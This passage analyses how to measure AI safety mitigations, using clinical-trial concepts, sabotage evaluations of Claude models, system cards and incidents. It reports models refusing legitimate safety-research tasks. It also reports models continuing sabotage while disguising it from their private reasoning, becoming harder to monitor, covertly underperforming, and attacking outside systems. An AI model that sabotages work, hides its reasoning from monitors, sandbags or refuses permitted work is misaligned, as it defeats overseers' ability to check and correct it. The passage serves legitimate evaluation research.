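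Predicting the untreated rate from earlier data can fail badly. Before the PrEPVacc trial, researchers followed 3,255 people at high risk of HIV in Uganda, Tanzania and South Africa, partly to estimate the infection rate to expect without PrEP. Kansiime and colleagues report that the rate was 4.3 per 100 person-years in 2019, 1.3 in 2021 and 0.4 in 2022 and 2023, when most of the trial's follow-up took place. They called the effect of time implausibly large and were unsure whether to extend the trend into the trial. Their predicted rate without PrEP ranged from 1.2 to 3.7, depending on how they handled the trend.

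Over the trial's roughly 700 person-years, those rates would mean about 8 or 26 infections. If 8 participants on the pills had caught HIV, the pills might have prevented almost no infections or about 70 percent of them, depending on which rate would have applied without the pills.

Developers make the same assumption when they use an earlier model as an external control, a comparison group from outside the study. Let *P*ₒₗ𝒹 be the failure rate of an earlier untreated model, *P*ₙₑ𝓌 the rate that the new model would have had without the mitigation, and *T* the rate of the new model with it. The apparent effect of the mitigation is

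*P*ₒₗ𝒹 − *T* = (*P*ₙₑ𝓌 − *T*) + (*P*ₒₗ𝒹 − *P*ₙₑ𝓌).

The difference between an earlier untreated model and a current treated one combines the mitigation's real effect with any change in the baseline. Suppose last year's untreated model sabotaged 30 percent of test tasks and this year's treated model sabotages 2 percent. The mitigation appears to have reduced sabotage by 28 percentage points. If this year's model would have sabotaged only 3 percent without it, the mitigation accounts for one point, and the company's other changes account for the remaining 27.

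Companies change many things between models, including the training data, the tasks and the amount of reinforcement learning. Within a year of the UK AI Security Institute's tests on a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. An untreated rate measured on one version might be out of date before researchers finished writing it up.

The FDA's guidance would limit external controls to dramatic effects on diseases with a highly predictable course, because untreated patients from the past tend to do worse than the control groups in randomised trials, which makes treatments look better than they are. Lenacapavir's effect was so large that even a large error in the baseline would not have explained it. But if a mitigation seems to halve a failure rate, a baseline estimate that was double the true rate would explain the whole improvement.

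AI researchers can rerun an old model on today's tests with today's judge, which is one advantage over doctors, who cannot re-examine patients from ten years ago. This removes differences in measurement, though not differences between the models. Researchers can also follow the guidance by choosing the external controls before comparing results and, if there are several, requiring the treatment to beat the best of them.

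### Comparisons that stay closer to the model

A checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, is a closer match than last year's model. Researchers can compare the failure rate of the last checkpoint before safety training with that of the finished model. This comparison assumes that the rest of the training would not have changed the failure rate by itself. That assumption was false in Anthropic's experiment with the reward-seeking model, where the starting checkpoint never attacked outside systems but the trained model did. If the company had mixed a perfect mitigation into that training, neither the checkpoint nor the trained model would have attacked anything, and the mitigation would have looked unnecessary.

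The choice of checkpoint also matters. When o3 believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise more than twice as often late in reinforcement learning as early in it. Both checkpoints came before safety training, so a lab that used the early one as its baseline could greatly underestimate what the safety training had to remove.

If safety training comes last, a lab can copy the final checkpoint before it and continue training both copies, with the safety data in only one. This gives an untreated control for the last stage and takes a fraction of the compute of a second full run. The method doesn't work if the mitigations run throughout training, because no checkpoint comes before them.

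Small-scale ablations compare small models with and without the mitigation. They take little enough compute to repeat with many seeds, but their results carry over only if the mitigation affects a large model in the same way. *Sleeper Agents* found that safety training easily removed a backdoor from the smallest models but failed on the largest. Training models of several sizes helps show whether the effect changes with scale. If a mitigation lowers the failure rate by 20 points in a small model, by 14 in one ten times larger and by 8 in one ten times larger again, the trend suggests a reduction of only about 2 points at the next step, whereas a lab that tested only the smallest model would have expected 20.

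In a withdrawal study, researchers start with the treated model and take the mitigation away. This is easiest with safeguards outside the model. For example, OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. In a contained copy of such a system, researchers could let the monitor record suspicious actions without blocking them, to see what it would have stopped. They would have to assume that the model acts the same whether or not the monitor can intervene.

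Mitigations in the model's weights are harder to withdraw, because removing them usually takes further training. Testing a mitigation by withdrawing it also assumes that the removal itself does not cause the failure. The FDA warns that a patient can get worse when a drug is stopped even if the drug had ceased to help, which makes it look as if the drug was still working. Similarly, training a model to stop refusing harmful requests could teach it that its users want harm. It might never have learned this without the original safety training. If the failure doesn't return, the mitigation may have removed it permanently, or the failure may never have been there.

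Finally, researchers can vary the strength of a mitigation, for example by training copies on a quarter, half or all of the safety data. The FDA accepts a trend across doses as evidence that a drug works, even without a placebo. This comparison works only if the failure rate changes within the range of doses tested. If every dose gives the same result, the doses may all work equally well or all do nothing, and researchers need a group with no dose to distinguish the two. Diluting Jose and Stastny's documents made little difference, so their effect was obvious only in comparison with the Llama model that had not been exposed to them.

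Researchers should assign the strengths of the mitigation themselves. In the HIV prevention trial PURPOSE 1, participants on F/TAF who took at least two tablets a week had much lower odds of infection than those who took fewer (odds ratio 0.11). But people who take their pills regularly may also be more careful in other ways.

### The Institute's search for sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute's case study is an example of a clean result with no untreated model for comparison. Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 as research assistants inside an AI company. The tasks included writing training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and choosing which monitors should watch a company's products. In some versions, the model being changed was the assistant itself. In each task, the assistant had ways to do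 the work badly on purpose. Another language model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands.

The researchers did not confirm any sabotage by the four models. The automated judge flagged a small share of conversations, and people who reviewed a sample of these found only false alarms. In most of these cases, the assistant gave a reasonable explanation for a poor choice, and the researchers' best guess is that it had misunderstood the task.

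Reviewing flagged conversations shows how often the judge raises false alarms, but not how much sabotage it misses. Souly and colleagues found the judge hard to tune because they had no confirmed examples of sabotage to tune it on. A model trained to sabotage research, like the ones in Treutlein and colleagues' audit, would have supplied some.

Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview also often refused the safety research tasks. They objected, for example, that models should be able to report wrongdoing, or that an AI should not help to train itself. An open refusal is not sabotage, but it removes the opportunity for it. If a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks, only 40 test whether it would sabotage the research. The refused tasks are probably also the ones the model objects to most, and so would have had the strongest reason to sabotage.

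The refusals give some evidence that the tests reflect real behaviour. While preparing the study, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format the scenario descriptions, and it refused because the research involved deception. A disposition that appears both in the tests and in ordinary work is less likely to be a product of the tests.

Comparisons between the four models are weaker than they look. The researchers chose the safety topics after talking to Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5, so these may be topics that those two models are especially likely to refuse. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often, but might have refused more if the topics had been chosen after talking to them instead.

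The Institute (UK AISI) then tested four newer Claude models on a larger set of 297 scenarios in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), and again found none that started sabotage on its own. Refusals had fallen to almost zero in the two newest, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The lack of sabotage is more informative for these two because they actually did the work. The fall in refusals also shows how quickly a baseline can become outdated. If a researcher tested a remedy for refusals on Opus 4.7 and used the earlier models as the control, even a remedy that did nothing would appear to reduce refusals greatly. Changes to the tests may also explain part of the fall.

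The new study added something closer to a positive control. The researchers had another model begin sabotaging a task, stopped it partway, and presented the unfinished work to the model under test as that model's own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 in none. The tests can therefore detect sabotage by real models, at least when another model has started it. When the earlier notes contained reasoning about the sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, in 65 percent of cases it made its work look more innocent than its private reasoning showed, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Models might hide sabotage even better when they start it themselves. The models could also distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

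### What system cards compare

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. In these reports, developers mostly compare the new model with their own earlier models. Anthropic, for instance, reports that Claude Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. This resembles a non-inferiority trial without a placebo. Both models have had extensive safety training, so the similarity doesn't show what either would do without it. The models will also look similar if the tests miss some kind of misbehaviour in both.

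OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more informative because Sol's failures show that the test can detect the behaviour. In this staged test, which imitates the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, the failure rate fell from 55.4 percent for Sol to zero for Astra. The result doesn't show why Astra passed. In more realistic work settings, misbehaviour fell only by a factor of two or three, as one would expect if training had fixed the tested situation better than the underlying tendency.

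Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify how this test related to the model's training. The company also added, correctly, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The comparison also assumes that OpenAI can detect misbehaviour equally well in both models. But OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In simulated coding work, monitors flagged behaviour that users would strongly object to about half as often in Astra as in Sol. The same drop would appear if both models misbehaved equally often but the monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 percent of Astra's. Milder flags were about as common in both models, which counts against the monitors being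 worse at detecting Astra's misbehaviour in general, though a model could hide its worst behaviour and not the rest.

In 2025, a reader of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 asked whether the card would look any different if the model were deceptive and misaligned. If not, the card gives no evidence against deception, however many tests it contains. The reader also suspected that Anthropic would keep testing and retraining until a version passed. Suppose the tests catch a bad model 80 percent of the time, and each retraining produces another bad model with an independent chance of passing. If five such models are tested, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will pass.

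Anthropic researchers who had worked on the card disputed that description. They said they had not trained hard against the alignment tests, but agreed that repeatedly trying to find and fix problems can have a similar effect. They had also tested earlier snapshots of the model, and thought a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point during development. This reasoning depends on a model being clumsy at deception before it becomes good at it.

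One of them said another reason for confidence was that Opus 4 could not fake good behaviour without its written reasoning sometimes revealing it. They also stressed that the alignment tests were never meant to prove the model safe, and that Anthropic had released it because it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

The argument from lack of ability was reasonable for Opus 4, but it gets weaker as models improve. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI's admission about Astra that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". For that kind of failure, the test results would probably look much the same whether or not the mitigation had worked.

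### What incidents add

An incident shows that a failure can happen outside a test designed to produce it, and it can also provide a missing comparison. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers can test such a claim by recreating the incident many times, with and without the safeguards. If the attack recurs only without the safeguards, the researchers have an untreated arm that fails and good evidence that the safeguards stop this attack. If it recurs in neither case, the recreation has no assay sensitivity. Even a good result may not carry over to the next incident, because the researchers already know what this one looked like.

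Incident reports can't supply a baseline rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many opportunities for failure there were. Five incidents could mean a rate of one in 2,000 or one in two million, depending on whether the model attempted 10,000 long tasks or ten million. The number of incidents is also uncertain, since companies don't notice every failure or publish every one they notice. If reports fall from ten a year to five after a new safeguard, the safeguard may have worked, people may have used the model less, or the failures may have become harder to spot.

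### What a clean result still rules out

Clean results have some value even without an untreated model for comparison. Suppose a model openly sabotages 5 percent of tasks like those in the Institute's newer study. If the researchers ran each of the 297 scenarios once and the runs were independent, the chance of detecting no sabotage would be less than one in a million. If the judge missed half of the sabotage, the chance would be about one in 1,800.

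Many of the failures researchers have worried about would be frequent and undisguised enough to detect. Sol failed the Hugging Face test more than half the time, and o3 acted covertly in 13 percent of cases before its training against scheming. A developer who sees no such failures in a new model has learned something useful about it, even without knowing which part of the training was responsible.

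The calculation does not apply to a model that misbehaves only when it predicts with high confidence that it won't be caught, a possibility that Souly and colleagues raise about their own results. It also helps little with very rare failures, which a few hundred tests would probably miss.
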